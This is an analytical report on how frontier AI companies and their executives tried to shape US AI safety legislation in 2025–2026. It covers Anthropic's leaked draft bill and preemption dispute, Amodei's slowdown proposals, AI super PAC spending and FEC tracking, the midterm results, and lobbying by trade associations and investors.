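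The clearest conflict between public and private positions is over preemption. Anthropic had publicly told Congress not to override state law without a regime at least as strong as its own framework, but it privately gave lawmakers a text that would override state law without such a regime. Staff authorized to speak for the company made both statements to the same legislature, about the same rule, within a few months of each other. This is much closer to the invented Larkfield case than OpenAI's white paper or its opposition to SB 1047 is.

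Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the company, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that federal policymakers had wanted to see the framework as a bill, that Anthropic had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices, and that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted passed.

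That would be a good defence of an incomplete draft that left state laws alone. It works less well here because Anthropic had made preemption conditional on a strong federal regime. The draft broke that condition by keeping the preemption and leaving out parts of the regime.

Cimino promised to revise the preemption language to match the framework, and to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He said the bar for blocking "can't be so high that the power never gets used", but defended a meaningful standard of proof as protection against abuse. He said the risk thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. He also said the draft preserved state common law on liability, which distinguishes it from the Illinois bill that OpenAI supported.

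Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, rejected much of this. Cimino had compared the blocking power to urgent action on workplace and chemical hazards, where officials weigh harms against benefits. Mowshowitz replied that a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He added that US workplace safety law lets officials get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer, and that Cimino's comparison therefore supports acting before hearing objections.

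Critics also disagreed with Anthropic about whether the draft would have left the government weaker than it is now. Cimino said that the draft didn't replace export controls or other national security powers. If so, the government would have kept the power it used in June 2026, when export controls led Anthropic to take models offline. By Stanciuc's account, no other agency or official could have suspended a model, which suggests that the government would have lost that power. Settling the question would require knowing how the draft treated an export order that had the effect of a suspension.

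Hashim attributes the draft to Anthropic's wish to protect itself as a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch." The export controls and the dispute with the Pentagon make that plausible, but Hashim is inferring the motive from events. Anthropic's concern about arbitrary government power was also public. The June framework proposed that no developer should be disadvantaged for reasons unrelated to its models' capabilities or evaluation record.

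On 7 December, Amodei said that he had not read the bill's text, that his team had gone beyond its task by turning legislative concepts into a complete document, and that the preemption language was too broad, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He also said that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

If Amodei hadn't read the draft, it is poor evidence of what he wanted. It still counts as Anthropic's request, because congressional offices received it from the people whose job is to tell them what Anthropic wants. The clause barring states from suspending models may also have reflected a real preference rather than careless drafting. By the summer Anthropic was already leaning towards letting only the federal government block models, although it described its thinking as still evolving.

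### Amodei's November plan and the charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined much stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The proposal had five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside the companies, "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and government influence over the pace of frontier development. The speed limits would make a developer wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

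On preemption, Amodei's essay reversed the leaked draft's emphasis. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as saying that any federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. That would still allow some preemption, and five principles are easier to agree with than a bill. It will be more useful to compare the essay with the revised text that Cimino promised.

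Anthropic has applied some of the plan to itself. It has begun working with embedded evaluators and will try a 14-day wait after training each model that "advances the frontier". Amodei also disclosed that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as intended). These voluntary steps are some evidence of sincerity because they slow the company down. But Anthropic can abandon them at any time, and the 14-day wait is at most a quarter of what the proposed law might require.

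*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. According to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", a term that usually means an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage. When Amodei published the June proposals, Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

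Sacks has also argued that safeguards for advanced systems could burden smaller companies and independent developers more than larger ones, EconoTimes reported. Anthropic's June framework would largely have avoided this because it covered only developers that trained models using more than 10^25 operations and that also either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up below both financial thresholds would have been exempt regardless of the size of its model. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the developers covered.

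The plan could still favour Anthropic over its large rivals. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would burden it less than a company starting from nothing. The speed limit would preserve the leader's lead if every developer had to wait equally. If it instead copied Anthropic's voluntary version and applied only to models that advance the frontier, the leader would wait while everyone else caught up. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company trying to lock in its dominance would be unlikely to choose a rule that delays only the leader.

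The leaked draft better supports a charge of self-interest, but nearly the opposite of the one Sacks makes. Sacks complains that Anthropic wants rules that are too heavy for others, while critics of the draft thought its rules were too light for Anthropic. Both complaints could be true of different clauses, but anyone citing the draft in support of Sacks would have to explain why a company seeking burdensome regulation wrote an audit requirement that was so easy to meet.

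### Which calls to slow down led to a request?

Amodei had first called for a slowdown in September 2026, two months after employees of several AI companies made a similar appeal in the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". In his essay, he asked companies to accept embedded evaluators, democratic governments to work with industry on the pace of AI, and the United States to seek coordination with China. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed the call, according to Axios.

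The essay did not lead to bill text at first. Cimino said in October that its ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out "if or how" to turn them into policy language. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic was offering the weaker draft as late as September, so for some time its chief executive was asking the public to support a slowdown while its lobbyists were offering Congress a bill without one. Although new ideas take time to draft, a congressional aide who had both documents in September could reasonably have concluded that the slowdown was optional.

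The timing mattered because Congress was already negotiating. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that a bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune was seen as the only one with a chance before 2027. Those talks stalled within weeks. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Democrats take control of both houses in January. That should make a federal floor easier to pass than it was in 2026. Amodei has said he will personally join the lobbying at state and federal level, so the next drafts should be easier to attribute to him.

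Altman's and Musk's support for the September call is weaker evidence of what OpenAI and xAI want from Congress. Endorsing someone else's essay commits neither company to any rule, and each could later oppose any part of a bill based on it. The same is true of Hassabis and Google.

OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay appeared. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to the Next Web article *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Amodei's speed limit would instead delay the use of a new model without limiting its abilities.

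OpenAI addressed the proposal to other developers, not to lawmakers. But an agreement among competitors to hold back their products might need legislation, because of the antitrust problem that developers were already lobbying on in October. If OpenAI requested an exemption limited to safety agreements, that would suggest it meant to carry out the plan. Brockman also funds a super PAC that campaigns for a national framework, and the candidates it supports may affect the result more than the proposal does.

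Four weeks earlier, Chris Lehane, now OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had set out the company's political thinking in a memo, "2028: The AI Election", which Politico published on 2 November, the day before the midterms. *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Lehane expects AI to be the main issue of the next presidential election and lists five questions for candidates: safety and human control, taxes, children and jobs, affordability, and the race with China. He recommends a "third path" between letting AI advance "without speed limits" and leaving control with "a self-appointed elite".

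Almost any safety law could be consistent with that path, including the FRONTIER Act and the weaker draft that Anthropic circulated. Lehane is much more definite about data centres. He compares supporting a moratorium on new ones to voting for the Iraq war in 2002, arguing that the United States might lose its lead to China for lack of computing power.

The memo's polling gives both Democrats and Republicans a reason to go further than Lehane does. It found that 66 percent of voters support continued AI development, including 53 percent who want stronger safeguards, while 24 percent favour a pause. Lehane presents this as support for continuing, but 77 percent of voters want either stronger safeguards or a pause, and only 13 percent want development to continue without stronger safeguards.

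## Election money: super PACs, their donors and the 2026 midterms

Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million to a network of super PACs that opposes strict AI regulation, fourteen months before he and Sam Altman proposed limits on AI's abilities. Election spending is weaker evidence of what a company wants than a letter to a committee, because it doesn't identify a clause or even a bill. But super PACs must report their donors and the candidates they spent money on, so readers can check those candidates' records on safety legislation.

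### Following a donation to a candidate

Super PACs report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes the reports online. Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains the three schedules that matter most. Schedule A lists the money a committee received, Schedule B the money it paid out, and Schedule E its independent expenditures, meaning spending that openly supports or opposes a candidate and is not coordinated with any campaign.

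Transformer, which covers AI policy, runs one of two trackers that make these reports easier to search. Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, runs the other, called Tech Influence Watch. Together they show how money from one donor could reach a race:

1. On 22 August 2025 Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $12.5 million to a super PAC called Leading the Future, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*.
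2. On 15 December Leading the Future sent $5 million to Think Big, its affiliate for Democratic races, according to Transformer's *Leading the Future*. The payment belongs on one committee's Schedule B and the other's Schedule A.
3. Think Big paid a Delaware company, Lantern Production Consultants, for campaign services.
4. Think Big reported spending $8.16 million against Alex Bores, a Democrat running for Congress in New York, according to Transformer's *Think Big*.

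By 31 March 2026, Leading the Future had raised $75.5 million, all but about $500,000 of it from Andreessen, his co-founder Ben Horowitz and the Brockmans. Leading the Future pooled its donors' money, so nobody can say that Andreessen paid for a particular advertisement.

Fundraising totals for the network can count transfers between its super PACs twice. Think Big had raised $25 million by mid-October, but $24.5 million of that came from Leading the Future. White's tracker puts the network's combined fundraising at $80.8 million, which may count one transfer twice. That total includes $5.5 million raised by Think Big, but the only donor Transformer lists for Think Big besides Leading the Future is the investor Ron Conway, who gave $500,000. The remaining $5 million is the size of one of the transfers, so the true total is probably nearer $76 million.

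Trackers also group donors by employer. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $3,154,900 under "Anthropic PBC", which is the sum of six employees' personal donations, not a donation from the company.

### Leading the Future

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025. According to Citation Needed, its main aim is a single federal AI framework that would override stronger state rules. It copied its structure from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network. Two other super PACs in the network are Think Big, which spends on Democrats, and American Mission, which spends on Republicans. In mid-October 2026, a fourth, Building the Future, began running ads for candidates who favour data centres. The network also includes a dark money group, Build American AI, which campaigns against stricter regulation.

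Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, half in August 2025 and half in February 2026. Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each on 12 September 2025, though Greg Brockman later withheld a second payment. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000.

OpenAI has also asked Congress for preemption, which is the network's aim. But the Brockmans gave their own money, and OpenAI is not among the network's listed top donors. The donations are strong evidence of what Greg Brockman wants but weaker evidence of what OpenAI wants, although he is its president. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), but that is a judgment about tactics and doesn't show that he disagrees with the network's aims.

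The network's ads are a poor guide to those aims. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a study for the investigative group Bellingcat, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. In Utah, Think Big praised the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA", while another ad in the study, in Texas, called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". A candidate's position on AI is a better guide to why an AI super PAC chose them, but the ads may never mention it.

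### Public First and the conditions on Anthropic's money

Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, for the Intercept, that Public First started a few months after Leading the Future and aimed to counter it. Public First says it wants stronger safeguards. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, leads its Jobs and Democracy PAC, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, leads Defending Our Values. Both PACs are affiliated with a dark money group, Public First Action.

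Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. News outlets widely assumed the money would pay for campaign ads, and for two months neither organization corrected them. In April an Anthropic spokesperson told Transformer that the company had barred Public First Action from using the money to influence federal elections (*Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*). Anthropic disclosed this only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Transformer thought the confusion had probably helped Public First by making it look like a more credible opponent to Leading the Future than it was.

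On 21 July Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million donation. It said that both donations were for "public education and policy" and could not pay for efforts to elect or defeat candidates at any level of government. In the same statement, the company called for governments to have a way to slow or block dangerous models. That position is closer to its June framework than to the draft bill that leaked in October.

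The restriction keeps Anthropic's money out of campaign ads, but the money can still help Public First Action spend more on elections. A nonprofit of this type can't make election campaigning its primary activity, which people usually take to mean that it must spend less than half its money on campaigning. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on education, it can spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections without exceeding that limit. Donors who might have paid for education can also pay for campaigning instead.

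Education and campaigning are also hard to tell apart. Public First Action said in ads that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and urged people to call him about AI safeguards. The ads may not count as political activity, because they didn't tell anyone how to vote.

Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, including $15.4 million from the nonprofit Public First Action, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*. FEC records don't show who gave the nonprofit that money. In June, Public First Action said it had raised $80 million, and a person familiar with the matter said only $20 million of it came from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). If both statements are right, other donors gave about $60 million, and Public First Action doesn't have to name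 them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, personally gave $1 million to the Public First network on 4 May 2026, and five other Anthropic employees together gave slightly more than $2 million. Super PACs exist to influence elections, so Amodei was funding the kind of activity that Anthropic had ruled out for its own gifts. That is not inconsistent, but any description of Anthropic as staying out of elections should mention it.

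### New York's 12th district

Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly, ran for Congress in Manhattan. Sledge found that the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against him in the Democratic primary. That was 42 percent of the $50.7 million they spent on all of the year's primaries.

Think Big spent about $8.2 million against Bores. It had spent more than $2.4 million by May, when the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center (2026) described its attack ads in a complaint to the FEC, so much of the money came late in the race. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $13.2 million supporting him according to Citation Needed, or $15 million according to Transformer. Both counts were made after the primary, so late spending can't explain the difference. One of the trackers may have missed a filing or counted an amended one twice.

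Fortune (2026) put the total at $27 million because it counted $19 million from pro-safety super PACs, including some outside the Public First network.

Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. No AI company had spent heavily to elect Lasher, and he told the companies behind the super PACs, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

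Bores, the candidate Leading the Future opposed, lost to Lasher, but the network may not have gained much, because Lasher supports a moratorium on data centres and Bores doesn't. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, suggested that the network should perhaps have backed Bores, according to an article reposted by the advocacy group Encode. In its election-night statement, the network didn't name Bores and said it supported "strong and smart guardrails".

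The race is weak evidence that AI money decides elections, since the side that spent more lost. It could still affect other legislators considering a safety bill, who now know that sponsoring one can draw millions of dollars in attack ads. But Bores drew even more in supportive spending.

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was praising state safety laws and urging large states to pass ones like New York's, even though its president's network had just spent $8.2 million against that law's sponsor, Bores. The spending and the praise can be reconciled, because the bill Bores first got through the legislature was much stronger than the one OpenAI came to accept.

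### Thirty million dollars through new Delaware companies

The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of its investigation. American Mission reported spending $17.4 million through Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big $21.3 million through Lantern Production Consultants. (The second figure happens to equal what both networks spent on the Bores race, but it covers Think Big's spending on many candidates.)

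On 5 May 2026, Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint asking the FEC to act against the super PACs American Mission and Think Big (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). It alleged that each had directed more than 90 percent of its spending to two companies that were registered in Delaware on the same day and used mail centres as their official addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

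A super PAC can lawfully hire a contractor that hires subcontractors. But it can't use a shell company to avoid naming the businesses that do the work, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*. The group considers it "inconceivable" that companies so new and unknown provided all the reported services, from consulting to making and placing ads. Leading the Future has said its tactics are legal.

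The arrangement hides the consultants, pollsters and advertising firms, though Schedules A and E still show the donors and candidates. The hidden names matter because a firm that worked for both a super PAC and the candidate it supports could pass information between them despite the ban on coordination. No evidence has emerged that this happened here. As of late October, the FEC couldn't act on the complaint because it lacked a quorum, so nobody has ruled on whether the payments broke the law.

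### Why the published totals differ

Leading the Future and its affiliates said in April 2026 that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That is almost twice what the FEC reports show. Some of the difference may be Build American AI's income, which the network doesn't have to disclose, and some may be unpaid pledges.

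The same gap existed earlier in the year. Leading the Future had reported raising $50.1 million in 2025 but was announcing $125 million by February, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). When it announced $15 million more in April, the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group critical of large technology companies, pointed out that the quarter's donations came from Andreessen and Horowitz and asked whether they were new money or part of earlier commitments. The later filings make the question more pressing. White's post-election figure is no higher than Transformer's figure for the end of March, so the super PAC seems to have received almost nothing after that date.

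Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (September 2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups. The $140 million that Leading the Future announced and Anthropic's $40 million also add up to $180 million. If Campaign Legal Center added those amounts to get its figure, the total includes unverified fundraising claims and money that Anthropic had barred from use in elections.

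The smaller figures mostly measure spending on candidates. PACs affiliated with Public First had spent $16.6 million on congressional races by June, according to OpenSecrets data reported by WYSU (2026), a public radio station. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) counts $79 million spent by AI groups across 68 House and Senate seats by 3 November, about $61 million of it by the two main networks.

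| Figure | What it measures | Type of money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| over $180 million | Gifts by AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and dark money groups, by September 2026 | Given, possibly including pledges | Campaign Legal Center |
| over $140 million | Fundraising announced by Leading the Future and its affiliates, April 2026 | Announced, possibly including pledges | Axios |
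| $75.5 million | Leading the Future's receipts to 31 March 2026 | Raised | Transformer |
| $50.1 million | Leading the Future's receipts in 2025 | Raised | Axios |
| $24.5 million | Leading the Future's payments to Think Big by mid-October 2026 | Transferred | Transformer |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs in federal races, to 3 November 2026 | Spent on candidates | White |
| $50.7 million | Both main networks in the primaries | Spent on candidates | Sledge |
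| $16.6 million | PACs affiliated with Public First, in congressional races by June 2026 | Spent on candidates | WYSU |

Citation Needed lists the Public First network as having raised $12.9 million and spent $23.3 million, which would require large debts. Transformer's page accounts for most of the discrepancy, because it lists $12.75 million from Public First Action that seems to be missing from Citation Needed's tracker.

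### Meta, Musk and the inauguration

FEC reports don't cover elections for state office. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that super PACs on both sides of the debate over AI regulation were trying to influence some state races by August 2026. Meta funds its own state-level committees. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an independent tracker, attributed $1.9 million in spending on candidates to Meta by 22 June. A reader would have to search each state's campaign-finance records to check that figure.

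Funding state committees is a sensible way for a company to influence state AI laws. But Meta also has a lot at stake in state laws on privacy and children's use of social media, so its support for a candidate is weak evidence of its position on catastrophic risk.

Steinhorn (2026) reports in *Elon Blew Half a Billion Dollars on Nothing* that Elon Musk spent $446 million on the midterms, more than five times as much as all the AI super PACs combined. By Steinhorn's count, Musk's candidates won one of 21 races. Musk owns a rocket company and has strong views on many subjects besides AI, so the money can't be read as xAI's position on safety legislation. xAI's actions on particular rules, such as signing the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, are better evidence.

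Campaign Legal Center traces the industry's recent political spending to Donald Trump's second inauguration, when AI companies and executives joined other donors in giving millions of dollars. It argues that these gifts bought influence over policy. The administration later opposed state AI laws, but that alone doesn't show that the gifts were the reason. Lobbying records show companies' inaugural gifts but not those of executives who aren't registered lobbyists.

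### The November results

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. News coverage of the super PACs' losses often combined AI and cryptocurrency money, as *AI and Crypto's Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly* (Gil, 2026) did. The two industries' super PACs spent $250 million, but cryptocurrency groups accounted for $170.5 million of it. The $64 million those groups spent on the losing side of the Ohio Senate race was most of the money that backed losers in competitive races.

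*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives race-by-race figures for the AI groups. The table covers the competitive races with AI money that had a result by the morning of 4 November. Some of the money went to primaries earlier in the year.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R), mainly from Leading the Future | Graham lost |
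| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) from Alliance for a Better Future | Rogers lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) from Public First | Marques lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) from Alliance for a Better Future | Collins lost |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) from Alliance for a Better Future | Hinson lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R), including an Alliance for a Better Future ad | Marshall lost |
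| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her from Guardrails Alliance | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) from Public First; $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) from You Can Push Back | Rutinel won |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) from Public First | Ricketts won |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group outside both networks. Guardrails Alliance and You Can Push Back favour stronger regulation.

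About $7.6 million of the roughly $10 million in these races backed the losing side, and more than half of that supported Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, had called her "Data Center Darline". Later filings raised the spending on Graham to $5.2 million, by Citation Needed's count.

### Why win rates mislead

A super PAC can raise its win rate by giving money to candidates who are almost certain to win, so White sorts races by how competitive they are before counting the results. In *Election results*, White classes a general election as competitive if the Cook Political Report, which rates races, calls it a toss-up or says that it leans towards one party. In other general elections, money for the favourite counts as backing a likely or safe winner. White uses polling to classify primaries. According to Citation Needed's *Elections*, the ratings date from late October, and a group achieves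 its goal if a candidate it supported wins or one it opposed loses.

Fairshake's win rate depends heavily on which races are counted. The network claimed victory in 86 of the 93 races it spent in, or about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

AI groups can cite equally flattering win rates. By the end of the main primaries, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future backed had won, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters, according to a CNBC article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and won 10, a rate of 91 percent, but 56 percent of the network's spending on candidates up to late October was on Bores, the one who lost.

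Stan reported that Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. A high win rate in November would therefore mainly reflect the network's choice of safe seats.

White thinks super PACs spend money on safe seats to buy or reward loyalty, and a member of Congress who was always going to win may still be grateful. Testing this would mean comparing recipients' votes on preemption with those of similar members who received nothing. A favourable vote alone would prove little, because the networks choose candidates who already agree with them.

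Counting only competitive races can also mislead. By White's definition, Leading the Future achieved its goal in New York when Bores lost, but the winner may turn out to be worse for the industry.

### How the networks explain the results

Public First's claim that the November results were "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" is only partly convincing. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, most Republicans backed by either side of the AI fight lost, according to Stan, and Public First's own candidate in Alabama was one of them. A strong year for Democrats would have produced much the same pattern even if voters had never thought about AI.

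There is better evidence that voters dislike data centres. Stan reported that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. In a Data for Progress poll of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said that support from an AI super PAC would make them less likely to back a candidate, though Guardrails Alliance paid for the poll. Neither result measures how much voters care about catastrophic risk.

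Leading the Future has been more reserved. After the New York primary, it didn't comment on whether the result reflected public opinion about AI. Before the general election, a Public First spokesperson claimed that the rival network was "going dark" and that its biggest backers were "walking away". The filings partly support this, since no large donation seems to have arrived after March. But Leading the Future kept spending until November and ended the election with just over $20 million left, almost as much as the Public First network had spent on candidates by late October.

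## Influence the registers miss: trade groups, funded organisations and pressure on critics

A super PAC has to name its donors, but a trade association can oppose a bill without saying which of its members wanted it to. Investors can lobby against a bill that would burden a company they partly own, and a company can pay for a campaign that runs under another name. In all these cases the company may not appear in the record of who opposed or supported the bill.

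### Trade associations and their members

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named CalChamber, TechNet and Chamber of Progress among the opponents of SB 1047. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), Chamber of Progress and seven other groups then asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill. No frontier developer signed the letter, which complained that parts of the bill went further than the EU AI Act.

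Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that every major AI company was either lobbying against SB 1047 or belonged to an association that was. These companies included Anthropic, which was negotiating amendments, and Microsoft, whose lobbyist told The Nation (2024) that the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law. Transformer added that an association's members don't necessarily share all its positions.

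The table covers three associations with known frontier developers among their members. A dash means that the sources give no position.

| Association | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Frontier developers among its members | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | Opposed | Opposed unless amended | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI (August 2024) | The Nation; California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |
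| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed | Google (August 2025) | Bloomberg Government; California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |
| Business Software Alliance | – | Opposed | Microsoft, OpenAI (August 2025) | Business Software Alliance |

How much you can infer about a company's position from its membership depends on the trade group. TechNet says that it lobbies "on behalf of our member companies", and Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, sits on its executive council. Chamber of Progress says in *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* that its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) lists Google as a member of Chamber of Progress. Google can therefore fairly say that it didn't choose the group's position on SB 53, though it could presumably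 stop paying the group.

Companies sometimes publicly support a proposal alongside their trade association. Meta and Microsoft both appear with TechNet on the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are not on the list, so for them it is evidence only of an association's position.

### SB 53: a supportive member and a silent one

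*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September, quotes a letter from Anthropic supporting the bill. It also quotes a joint letter from TechNet, CalChamber and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposing the bill unless it was amended.

Anthropic approved of the bill's provision that developers who broke their own commitments would "face monetary penalties". The associations thought a $1 million penalty was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to fix a violation before being penalised. Anthropic praised the whistleblower protections, which the associations called unnecessary. Anthropic also wanted to exempt small companies, while the associations argued that the law should cover any dangerous model, whoever made it.

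Anthropic's letter is much better evidence of its position than TechNet's. But if Anthropic was still a member, its dues were helping to fund lobbying against a bill it had endorsed. The Nation's list of members is a year older than the hearing, but an archived copy of TechNet's membership page from September 2025 could show whether Anthropic still belonged. In 2026, TechNet also objected to the Illinois audit law that both Anthropic and OpenAI supported.

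OpenAI's stance is harder to determine because it took no formal position on SB 53, but the Business Software Alliance opposed the bill outright in *Senate Bill 53* (2025), a letter of 21 August. A footnote in the letter lists OpenAI and Microsoft as members of the alliance. The alliance called independent audits premature and the definition of "dangerous capability" unworkable. It also complained that developers would have to report trivial incidents, such as an employee gaining access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) through a clerical error.

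Fifteen days later, lawmakers had dropped the audits and the separate definition of dangerous capability. They had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Unauthorised access to a model's weights now counted as a critical incident only if it led to death or injury. According to the committee's analysis, these changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. They may not have been a response to the alliance, since CalChamber and its partners had been sending objections since July.

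None of this proves that OpenAI wanted the audits removed, and by 2026 it supported them in Illinois. According to The Decoder, Jason Kwon later said that OpenAI hadn't opposed SB 53 and had only sent comments on harmonising it with other standards. That is a fair account of what OpenAI did in its own name, but it omits that an association to which OpenAI belonged had opposed the bill.

### Investors

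Transformer pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator both owned stakes in OpenAI. Both firms also had registered lobbyists working on SB 1047, according to Ghaffary (2024). In a letter to Senator Wiener dated 2 August, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. The venture capital industry's association, the NVCA, wrote to the Assembly four days later to oppose the bill (*SB 1047 Letter of Opposition*, 2024). OpenAI's own letter of opposition followed on 21 August.

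These investors had their own reasons to oppose the bill and weren't simply standing in for OpenAI. The association spoke for thousands of start-ups and their backers. Wiener replied to such critics that the bill covered only developers spending more than $100 million on training a model or $10 million on fine-tuning one (adapting it with further training), which would have exempted most start-ups. If the investors believed him, concern for large holdings such as OpenAI becomes a more likely motive, but they may not have.

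### The child-safety coalition that OpenAI funded

The best-documented case in which a developer's name did not appear concerns children's use of chatbots, not catastrophic risk. According to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, OpenAI's lobbyists opposed a 2025 California bill that the advocacy group Common Sense Media co-sponsored and Newsom vetoed. The two organisations then prepared rival ballot measures. On 9 January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the two measures had been merged into one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act.

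OpenAI supported the measure publicly from the start, but its support for the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, a group formed to promote the policy, was much less visible. A San Francisco Standard investigation, summarised in Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*, found that OpenAI was the coalition's only funder and that the coalition had asked child-safety organisations for their backing without mentioning OpenAI in its messages or on its website. One nonprofit leader called the emails "pretty misleading", and at least two groups withdrew.

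Gizmodo's phrase "secretly funded" is a little too strong. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a California campaign-finance form that the company's Ann O'Leary signed on 22 January, names the committee as "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI", followed by a reference to child safety. Anyone who searched the state's records before answering the emails could have found the link. But few people look up campaign filings when a child-safety group writes to them, and the coalition could easily have used its full registered name.

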